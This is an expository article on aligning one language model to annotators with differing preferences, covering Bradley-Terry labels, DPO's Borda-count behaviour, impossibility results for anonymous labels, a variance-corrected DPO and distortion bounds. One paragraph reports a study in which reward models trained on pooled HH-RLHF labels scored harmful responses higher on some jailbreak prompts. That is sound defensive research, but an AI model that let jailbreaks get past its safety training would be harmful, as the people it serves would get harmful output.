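# Direct alignment with heterogeneous preferences: what preference data can and cannot teach a single model

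## One model for people who disagree: the setting and the goal

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward responses that people like. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and say which one they prefer; each choice is a label. The usual methods train one model on all the labels, as though a single person had supplied them. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) asked what this training achieves when the annotators belong to hidden types with different preferences. Their answer depends on how much the developers know about who gave which label. They also proved that some goals cannot be achieved with any number of labels.

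### From labels to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and the model can reply bluntly or gently. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a number, its reward, and assumes that a person prefers the gentle reply with probability

P(gentle ≻ blunt) = σ(r(gentle) − r(blunt)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, the person picks each one half the time. The person picks the response with the higher reward 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, 88 percent when it is 2, and 95 percent when it is 3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same model by giving each item a strength. An item wins in proportion to its strength, and its reward is the logarithm of that strength.

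The logistic formula also has a psychological reading. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each annotator has a fixed utility for every response, random noise shifts it at the moment of choice, and the annotator picks the response that then looks better. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the result is the logistic formula. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that other kinds of noise lead to other curves in place of σ. Only the gap between rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to all of a person's rewards changes none of their choices. The noise also has the same spread for every annotator.

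Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, choosing the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable. They then train the language model to score well on those rewards without drifting far from where it began. If π is the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and π₀ is the reference policy, meaning the model before preference training, the training maximizes

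(expected reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy.

The second stage is hard to tune. Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the labels with a single loss function. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its derivation takes three steps.

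First, the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 1, a reward gap of 2 makes the better response about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the worse one, as it was before.

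Solving the equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The first term is the induced reward of π, the reward for which π would be the optimal policy. Computing Z would require summing over every possible response, but Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

Finally, put that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula:

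P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = σ( β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) − β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) ).

The probability of a label now depends only on the policy and the reference policy. DPO searches for the policy that makes the observed labels most probable. If all annotators share one reward function and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, DPO is consistent under mild conditions, meaning it converges to the optimal policy as the data grow without limit.

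### Hidden types

Shirali and colleagues divide people into user types and replace the shared reward function with a separate one for each type. Each type's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model under its own rewards. The probability that a random annotator prefers y₂ to y₁ is then the average of the types' probabilities, weighted by each type's share of the population.

An average of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. In a single model, odds multiply: the odds of y₃ against y₁ equal the odds of y₃ against y₂ times the odds of y₂ against y₁. Averaging probabilities breaks this rule. The paper's example has two types of people, with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) for three responses. In an equal mixture, people choose y₂ over y₁ 73.1 percent of the time and y₃ over y₂ 80.6 percent of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches those two figures implies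 that people choose y₃ over y₁ 91.9 percent of the time, but the mixture gives 91.7 percent. The error is small because the two types nearly agree. If the rewards are (0, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 4) instead, the single model implies 89 percent and the mixture gives 98 percent.

No single reward function reproduces the labels of a mixed population, even with unlimited data. Fitting one anyway produces a compromise between the types. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the resulting score depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons, which label model they assumed and which loss they used. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) separate the problem of generalizing people's stated preferences to new outputs from that of deciding how to combine preferences that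 conflict. They argue that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on generalization.

### When a single policy makes sense

When people disagree, Shirali and colleagues see two reasons to want a single policy rather than different policies for different users. First, the system may be unable to tell a user's type at the moment of use. Second, personalization may do harm, as when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, the correct dose of a medicine should not depend on the politics of the person asking.

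Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Procaccia is an author of both papers). They write that a shared standard is plausible for safety, but generally not for tasks where people's idea of right behavior differs with background, culture or belief. The tone of comments on a poem is surely one of these tasks, and a model that knows its user could be blunt with some people and gentle with others.

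Personalization is also difficult because demographic groups explain only part of the variation in preferences, people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and narrow groups leave too little data to train on. Halpern and colleagues also worry about echo chambers. They instead propose an ensemble of a few weighted reward functions, each used to train its own policy. The ensemble must be pairwise calibrated, meaning that if 70 percent of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions carrying 70 percent of the weight should rank it higher, and the shares should match in this way for every other pair.

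Developers can then use the ensemble to show the user a range of answers, merge those answers into a consensus statement, or pick the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared. They can also draw a policy at random according to the weights, so that the mix of answers over many requests reflects the mix of views.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of on the order of 1/ε reward functions is enough for an average squared error of ε. The reasoning is similar to that behind opinion polling. If each annotator has a fixed ranking, the share estimated from k randomly drawn annotators has a variance of at most 1/(4k), so with 25 annotators the expected squared error is at most 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points or less. Finding a good ensemble is harder than proving that one exists, since nobody observes the annotators' full reward functions, and finding a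 perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even with a single prompt and exact preference shares. In experiments, a step-by-step training procedure nevertheless produced ensembles with lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. The method does not identify the actual groups in the population, because infinitely many different mixtures of people fit the same preference shares. Halpern and colleagues accept any ensemble that matches those shares.

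The labels often don't show which of these approaches a case calls for. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that each split fifty-fifty on a pair of responses. In the first, everyone answers at random. The second consists of two equal camps with firm, opposite views. In the third, everyone would rather have declined to choose, but the form allowed only two answers. Averaging away the noise suits the first population and personalization suits the second, while the third needs to be asked a further question. If the labels are anonymous and the choice is forced, no statistical test can tell the three populations apart.

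### Why the average reward

Shirali and colleagues aim for a single policy, so they need a rule that combines the types' separate rewards for a response into one number. Suppose the rule depends only on the types' rewards for that response and must rank responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the labels. Their Proposition 3.1 shows that, under weak regularity conditions, such a rule must be affine, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

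The proof starts from the fact that labels depend only on the differences between a type's rewards. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, even if the constant differs between types. Data therefore cannot determine these constants, and the comparison of two responses must not depend on them. If **r**₁ and **r**₂ list the types' rewards for two responses and **c** lists the constants, the difference f(**r**₂ + **c**) − f(**r**₁ + **c**) must be the same for every **c**. The difference is then a function ψ of **r**₂ − **r**₁ alone, and ψ must satisfy Cauchy's functional equation, ψ(**a** + **b**) = ψ(**a**) + ψ(**b**), whose only continuous solutions are linear.

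The wording contains a small slip. Requiring only a stable ranking would also allow any increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, because it ranks responses identically. But the paper explains a well-defined goal as one that yields the same optimal policy for all rewards consistent with the labels, which is a stricter requirement. The optimal policy depends on the size of the differences in f as well as their sign, so this requirement rules out the exponential but not the weighted sum.

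The poem example shows what the proposition excludes. Suppose type A gives the blunt reply a reward of 3 and the gentle reply a reward of 1, while type B gives them 2 and 5. Adding 10 to both of A's rewards changes no label. Max-min chooses the response whose worst-off type has the highest reward, and Nash welfare multiplies the types' rewards together. Min-max regret minimizes the largest shortfall of any type from its own best response.

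| Goal | Original rewards (blunt, gentle) | A's rewards raised by 10 (blunt, gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min: lowest reward | 2, 1: blunt | 2, 5: gentle |
| Nash welfare: product | 6, 5: blunt | 26, 55: gentle |
| Average reward, equal shares | 2.5, 3: gentle | 7.5, 8: gentle |
| Min-max regret: largest shortfall | 3, 2: gentle | 3, 2: gentle |

Under max-min and Nash welfare, the choice reverses even though every annotator would still give the same answers. Shirali and colleagues choose the weighted sum that weights each type by its share of the population, because any other would count some people more than others. Their goal is the policy that maximizes this average reward minus the usual penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

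### How much the argument proves

The last row of the table, min-max regret, shows that the proposition does not rule out everything except sums. Regret is the gap between a type's reward for a response and its reward for its favorite, so the unknown constant cancels and min-max regret is perfectly stable. The proposition does not apply to it because it scores a response partly by the rewards of other responses. Min-max regret can disagree with the average. If 90 percent of people gain 1 from a response and 10 percent lose 4, the average favors the response and min-max regret rejects it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this criterion to obtain a single policy. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Borda count, a voting rule that is important in the next section, is outside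 the proposition for the same reason. Max-min can also be outside it, if it compares the types' gains over some fixed response instead of their raw rewards.

The drawback of these alternatives is that adding a response can change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose the poem example also includes a savage reply, which A rates at 6 and B at 0. The largest shortfalls are now 3 for the blunt reply, 5 for the gentle one and 5 for the savage one, so min-max regret switches from gentle to blunt, even though the added reply is not selected. Economists call the condition that rules out such reversals the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is attractive for a language model because nobody can list all the model's possible responses. But it is an extra condition, and the proposition depends on it as much as on the limits of the labels.

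Welfare economists reached nearly the same result half a century ago. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) considers a planner who ranks social states from individuals' utility functions and can compare the units of different people's utilities but not their zero points. If the ranking must also satisfy independence, the Pareto principle (if nobody loses and somebody gains, the change is an improvement) and anonymity (names do not matter), the only possible rule is the utilitarian sum. The Pareto principle and anonymity restrict the weights further than Proposition 3.1 does, since an affine rule could give a type zero or even negative weight.

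The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons, which are about whether one person is better off than another, from unit comparisons, which are about how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss. Utilitarianism requires unit comparisons, while max-min requires level comparisons, which cannot be made from labels. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, called the combination of comparable units and incomparable levels "somewhat arbitrary". It is less arbitrary in preference training, because Bradley-Terry labels provide exactly that combination.

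The units of reward may not be comparable across types, because the model infers the size of a type's rewards from how consistently the type answers. Type B prefers the gentle reply by 3 and so picks it 95 percent of the time. If B's annotators were in a hurry and their noise doubled, they would pick it only 82 percent of the time. The fitted gap would fall to 1.5, below A's gap of 2 in the other direction, and the average would now favor the blunt reply even though B's annotators care as much as before. The model can compare types only because it assumes they all have the same noise level. The labels can't be used to test this assumption, because a type with strong preferences and noisy answers can produce the same labels as one with weak preferences and steady answers.

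The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed comparing people in this way in 1881, treating the smallest perceptible increases in pleasure as equal for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) revives the idea with just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person detects with some fixed probability, commonly 75 percent. Under Bradley-Terry, the 75 percent threshold is a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, for every type, so averaging rewards amounts to applying Edgeworth's rule to choices between responses. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the idea by appealing to ordinary moral judgment. A young athlete should carry an old man's heavy bag because the effort is small for the athlete and great for the old man, and counting noticeable differences captures that. They add that being meaningful does not make such a comparison the right basis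 for ethics. Annotators' consistency may also reflect patience, expertise or familiarity with the task more than the strength of their preferences.

One could instead set every type's favorite response to 1 and its least favorite to 0, which removes the influence of noise levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that this counts a modest person content with cheap food as just as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar. With only two responses, this scaling also makes each response's average equal to the share of people who prefer it.

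Shirali and colleagues call aggregation "inherently a social and policy question", and say a policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people. They allow that in some cases people may have no reward function to average, and the goal would then have to be defined directly in terms of choice probabilities. They regard the trained policy as a tool for making decisions, and warn against treating it as a statement of what the population collectively wants.

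## Anonymous labels: what DPO learns and why the average is out of reach

The usual training methods treat preference data as anonymous, ignoring who gave each label. Given unlimited labels from a mixed population, DPO still converges to a definite policy. Shirali and colleagues show that this policy's induced reward ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

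### Why DPO ranks by Borda count

Write s(y) for the induced reward of DPO's policy. With unlimited data, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to each s(y) is zero at the optimum, which gives one equation per response:

average over y′ of σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y ≻ y′).

Both averages weight each alternative y′ by how often the dataset contains it. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards imply, and it is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher induced reward.

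The result adapts a theorem from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) about the reward models used in RLHF. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives matching equations for those models, in which the fitted rewards reproduce each response's average win rate, apart from a small correction for regularization.

If all annotators share one reward function, the Borda order matches the reward order. In a mixed population it can differ from the order of average rewards, because σ flattens out as reward gaps grow. For example, tripling a reward gap from 3 to 9 makes a person less than five percentage points more likely to pick the better response. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when rewards are linear in a response's features and the differences between responses follow a normal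 distribution, standard fitting recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so their choices vary less and they get less weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. Most of them would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. The researchers add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

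### Medium summaries and a flipped order

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally common types who judge summaries by length. In the Borda counts below, a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4/3 | 49.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.2% |
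| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 49.9% |

Short and long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium first. Types A and C mildly prefer medium to short, and together they outweigh B's strong opposite preference. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often, the optimal policy would write medium summaries 26 percent of the time, while DPO's policy writes them 34 percent.

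The Borda count also depends on which responses the developers happened to sample. In another of the paper's examples, half the population has rewards (6, 1, 4) for three responses and the other half has (3, 9, 4). The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so y₂ should rank first. In direct comparisons, people choose y₂ over y₁ 50.2 percent of the time. But y₁ beats y₃ 57.5 percent of the time, while y₂ beats it only 52.0 percent of the time, so sampling y₃ more often raises y₁'s Borda count relative to y₂'s. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common, DPO ranks y₂ first when y₃ makes up less than about 3.7 percent of the sampled responses, and y₁ first when it makes up more. The ranking changes even though people's preferences stay the same, and more data would not prevent this.

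*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains this sensitivity. A single Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly only if each response has a fixed strength and the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. Otherwise, fitting minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so the model fits common pairs more accurately and rare pairs less accurately.

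Developers can guarantee an exact fit by drawing the winning responses from one source, such as a good text generator, and the losing ones independently from another, such as a bad generator. But the fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities, so it describes the generators and may have little to do with what people want.

Near-duplicate responses can also shift sampling shares. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding close copies of a response can substantially change the rewards that standard RLHF learns. Their alternative gives less weight to responses that resemble others, which makes the fitted rewards stable. These rewards still match weighted win rates, so they are not average rewards either.

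### How often it matters

To see how often real opinions produce such reversals, Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They treated party leanings as types and estimated each type's rewards from the share of its members who picked each answer. A change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the 1,519 questions (20 percent) and the top answer in 136 (9 percent). In half of the 306 questions, a shift from uniform sampling of less than 0.23 in total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move from some answers to others, was enough to change the ranking.

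For one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A shift of 0.2 in the sampling changed the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues looked for such cases, but report in an appendix that the Borda and average rankings agree for most questions. They suggest that the parties often gave similar answers. Party leaning is a coarse way to divide people, so the surveys may understate how much individuals disagree. The respondents also never compared two answers, so Shirali and colleagues calculated the pairwise choices from the estimated rewards.

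Siththaranjan and colleagues found a more worrying case in chatbot data. In some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in others the less harmful one, so the criterion acts as a hidden type. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 3.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for one trained on both kinds of label. When they instead fitted a distribution of scores to each response and judged responses by the low end of that distribution, the rate fell to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Pooling the labels was harmful here, but the experiment does not show that the average reward would have done better.

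### Two populations with the same labels

No other method can reliably recover the average from anonymous labels. Consider two responses and two populations. In population P, everyone has a reward gap of about +0.496 in favor of the second response. In population Q, 85 percent of people have a gap of +1 and the other 15 percent have a gap of −10. The probability that a random annotator picks the second response is

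- P: σ(0.496) ≈ 0.621
- Q: 0.85 · σ(1) + 0.15 · σ(−10) ≈ 0.621

The average gap is about +0.50 in P and −0.65 in Q, so the second response is better for P and worse for Q. But anonymous labels are drawn independently from the same distribution in both populations, so a method is as likely to rank the responses incorrectly for Q as it is to rank them correctly for P, however many labels it has. DPO gives the second response an advantage of 0.496 in both cases. A single Bradley-Terry model fits both populations perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that people agree.

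The same thing can happen with gaps less extreme than −10. If 26 percent of people have a gap of −3 and the rest have +1, the second response wins 55 percent of the time even though its average gap is slightly negative. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with just two annotators and unlimited data, every method is arbitrarily far from the average reward for some pair of annotators. They note that earlier work on separating mixed preferences succeeds only when there are enough different responses to compare. Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem because their reward ensembles are designed to match the 62.1 percent, not the average.

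Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues extends the impossibility to any number of responses and any continuous choice model. Their first proof takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a million, and adds people who value all responses equally until the original members are one in a million. The two changes cancel, so the average reward stays the same. But a dataset of 1,000 labels now has a 99.9 percent chance of containing only random choices by indifferent people. A method that needed only some fixed number of labels for a given average reward would have to find the right ranking, whatever it was, from these random choices, which is impossible.

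This proof rules out any bound on the sample size that depends only on the average reward. It does not show that every method must fail however large the dataset, because the original members still shift the shares slightly and enough data could reveal the shift. The example of P and Q does show this, since their labels have exactly the same distribution and no amount of data can separate them.

### When the majority agrees with the average

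In Q, the majority and the average disagree because many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. Aouad and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. For any two responses, the difference between a person's rewards is then as likely to be a given amount above the average difference as the same amount below it. Choices split evenly when the average difference is zero, and a response's share grows as the average difference shifts in its favor. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average reward.

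Even when the majority and the average agree on every pair, standard fitting can get the ranking wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such populations exist. The Borda count adds up margins of victory over all alternatives, and a response can lose a direct comparison but make up for it with bigger wins elsewhere. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues ignores the margins. If Y is 1 when the annotator picks y₁ and 0 when the annotator picks y₂, it chooses the reward function u that minimizes

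−E[(2Y − 1) · sign(u(y₁) − u(y₂))].

Each label adds −1 to the loss if u ranks the pair as the annotator did and +1 if it does not. The best u agrees with the majority on every pair, so under symmetry it ranks by average reward. The sign function is hard to optimize because it jumps at zero, so in practice the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training goes on.

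In the linear case, the method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The method also leaves the overall scale of the rewards unknown, so developers have to choose the strength of the KL penalty without knowing that scale.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real Americans' answers to about 500 questions each. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and asked how likely that person was to prefer one response to the other, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a reward function to each twin, treated the average of these functions as the truth, and trained on simulated labels. Standard fitting disagreed with the true average on 12 percent of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed on 8 percent, even though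 the setup did not enforce symmetry. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that tracks who gave each label and sorts annotators into groups.

These results come from a population whose preferences varied fairly little. A single language model produced all the preferences, and two twins differed by only ten percentage points on average. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method again predicts preferences more accurately than standard fitting. But nobody knows the true average in real data, so better predictions cannot confirm that the ranking follows it.

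We cannot use anonymous labels to check the symmetry assumption either, since P and Q have identical labels even though only P is symmetric. Economists often assume that tastes are normally distributed, which makes them symmetric. Symmetry seems least plausible for offensive or dangerous responses, where a few people may have much more at stake than everyone else.

### Limiting the loss

Without symmetry, a method can still limit how far it falls short of the best average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this shortfall by distortion. Distortion is the highest average reward any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over populations. A method with a distortion of 2 therefore guarantees at least half of the highest achievable average. A policy is permitted if its KL divergence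 from the reference policy stays within a set limit. Each person's rewards lie between 0 and some maximum G, so G is also the largest possible reward gap.

The bounds depend on how much σ flattens. For small gaps, a person's choice probability shifts by 0.25 per unit of reward. Over the range from 0 to G, the shift averages (σ(G) − 1/2)/G per unit. If people choose their least favorite response over their favorite 1 percent of the time, G is about 4.6 and the average shift is about 0.107 per unit, so a weak preference can count up to 2.34 times as much per unit of reward as a strong one.

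If each person gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below this ratio when there are many responses. In the proof, a small minority gives one response the maximum reward, and everyone else slightly prefers every other response. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair splits fifty-fifty. The minority's favorite has 2.34 times the average reward of any other response, but no method can identify it from the labels.

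Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, without fitting rewards. Such a policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average reward, and converting that win rate into rewards introduces a factor of 2.34. For RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, the proof needs this conversion twice, because the Borda count compares responses only by how each does against the sampled alternatives. The guarantee is therefore 2.34 squared, or about 5.5. For large G, the bounds are as follows.

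| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | at least about G/2 | at least about G/2 |
| Nash learning | about G/2 | about G/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about G, at most of order G² | can grow exponentially with G |

The exponential loss arises when the dataset and the reference policy give most weight to different responses. Suppose G = 10 and almost everyone has rewards (1, 0, 10) for three responses, while two people in 10,000 have (0, 10, 0). The average reward of y₁ is about 500 times that of y₂. Both nearly always lose to y₃, but y₂ loses slightly less often because the two people in 10,000 almost always choose it over y₃. If nearly all comparisons involve y₃, the fitted reward of y₂ is therefore higher than that of y₁. If the reference policy also almost never produces y₃, the KL limit keeps y₃ rare, and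 RLHF mainly shifts probability from y₁ to y₂.

The distortion of RLHF can even be unlimited if developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when developers sample the responses from the reference policy, so the exponential bound may not apply in that case.

Nash learning does not solve the problem of P and Q, because with two responses it picks the majority's favorite, which is the wrong choice for Q. If each type's less preferred response has a reward of 0, the averages in Q are 1.5 for the first response and 0.85 for the second, so the distortion is 1.76. This is well within the guarantee of about 5 for G = 10. The lower bound for all methods assumes one label per person, and Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate method might exploit correlations between several labels from the same person.

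## Several labels from the same person: how much they reveal

Populations P and Q produce identical anonymous labels, but asking each person the same question twice would distinguish them. Everyone in P mildly prefers the second response and often changes their answer. In Q, 15 percent of people pick the first response almost every time. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of difference to correct DPO when developers know which labels came from the same person.

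### Correcting DPO for disagreement

The policy that maximizes the average reward has induced reward gaps equal to the average gap across types. DPO models the probability of a label as the logistic function σ of this average gap. In a mixed population, the probability is the average of the types' logistic functions, which differs because σ is curved. Suppose half the population has a gap of 0 between two responses and the other half has a gap of 2. The average gap is 1, and σ(1) is 73.1 percent, but people choose the better response only 69.0 percent of the time. From that share, DPO estimates a gap of 0.80.

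A Taylor expansion around the average gap comes closer. If Δ is a type's gap and Δ̄ is the average,

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ).

The first-derivative term drops out because the types' deviations from the average cancel. The second derivative σ″ is negative for positive gaps and positive for negative ones, so in this approximation disagreement moves the population's choices toward an even split. In the example, the variance is 1 and the formula gives 68.6 percent.

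Shirali and colleagues call their method first-order corrected DPO. Where DPO predicts a label with probability σ(h), the corrected version uses

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V,

where h is the gap between the policy's induced rewards, V is an estimate of the variance and α is the strength of the correction. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the expansion corresponds to α = 1. Training then proceeds as in DPO, except that the expression can fall below zero, so the researchers put a small positive floor under it before taking its logarithm.

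### Estimating the variance from linked labels

Anonymous labels aren't enough to estimate V. Proposition 5.2 of Shirali and colleagues proves this for M-estimators, which minimize a sum of losses with one term per data point. Most practical learning methods, including DPO, are M-estimators. With unlimited data, the sum depends on the population only through the share of people who choose each response, and populations with the same share can have different variances. The problem goes beyond M-estimators, since P and Q produce identical anonymous labels but the variance is 0 in P and about 15.4 in Q.

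Lemma 5.3 shows how to approximate the variance when each data point links two labels from one person. Developers train a joint likelihood model J, which takes two comparisons and predicts the probability that the same person picks the second response in both. Giving J the same comparison twice yields J₁, the probability that a person would pick y₂ on two independent occasions. Giving it the comparison and then its reverse yields J₂, the probability of picking y₂ the first time and y₁ the second. The sum J₁ + J₂ is the share of people who pick y₂ on a single occasion, and the estimate is

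V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ̄)².

The numerator is exactly the variance of the types' choice probabilities. Dividing it by the squared slope of σ converts it to a variance in rewards, treating σ as a straight line. Since Δ̄ is unknown, the method uses the policy's own gap h instead. In the example with gaps of 0 and 2, the formula gives a variance of 0.94 at the true average gap, and the corrected loss recovers an average gap of 1.01.

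The two labels from the same person can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. J must then generalize from pairs of different comparisons to a repeated comparison, and errors in this generalization carry over into V.

In P, two independent answers from one person both favor the second response 38.6 percent of the time. In Q they do so 45.4 percent of the time, so linked labels can be used to tell the two populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such a comparison doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. They take the rate at which two different people's answers differ and subtract the rate at which one person's repeated answers differ. Both rates are 47 percent in P. In Q, different people still disagree 47 percent of the time, but one person's two answers differ only 33 percent of the time.

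Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat labels on a small subset and leaving most labels anonymous. Repeat labels can't distinguish people who answer at random from people who would rather not choose. Telling them apart requires an option to abstain. Stable disagreement may also come from people reading the instructions differently rather than from a difference in values.

### Where the correction fails

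Knowing that Q is divided is not enough to find its average gap. Lemma 5.3 gives Q a variance of about 1.3, far below the true 15.4. Because σ is nearly flat at the minority's gap of −10, choice probabilities barely reflect how strong the minority's preference is. Even with the true variance, the expansion would be inaccurate. At Q's average gap of −0.65, it would predict that 89 percent of people pick the second response, but only 62 percent do.

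With α = 1, the correction makes DPO's error in Q worse. Training from the reference policy ends with a gap of about 0.74 in favor of the second response, compared with 0.50 for ordinary DPO. The method treats the majority's lead as an underestimate of the average gap. That is right for gaps of 0 and 2, which lie evenly around their average, but wrong for Q, where the majority prefers one response and the average gap favors the other.

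Shirali and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Of three equally common types, one has its ideal response at the prompt's own position, one ten places before it and one ten places after. Each type's reward falls linearly with distance from its ideal until it reaches zero. The optimal policy favors responses about ten places to either side of the prompt, while DPO favors those around the prompt's own position. With α = 1, the corrected policy already favors the two sides, and larger values of α bring it closer to the optimum.

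A larger α does not always improve the ranking. For Q, the first response ranks higher only when α is above about 3.7. But if a population is split evenly between gaps of +4 and −3, ordinary DPO ranks the responses correctly and an α of 2 reverses them. Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, but they used the loss that needs a label from every type, so the only evidence for the corrected loss comes from the simulation.

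### How many repeats are enough

No method can reliably find the average from two labels per person. In a third population, R, 80 percent of people have a gap of about +1.11 and 20 percent have one of about −2.20.

| Population | Average gap | Two labels both favor the second response | Three labels all favor it | DPO's gap | Corrected gap (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.50 | 38.6% | 24.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
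| Q | −0.65 | 45.4% | 33.2% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| R | +0.45 | 45.4% | 34.0% | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Populations Q and R look the same with two labels per person, although their averages have opposite signs. They can be distinguished with a third label, but other populations look the same even with three labels per person and still have different averages.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, but the mathematics applies equally to responses. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each model on each task, and the goal is to rank the models by average utility. The number of times a person must repeat the same comparison grows as log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore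 adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

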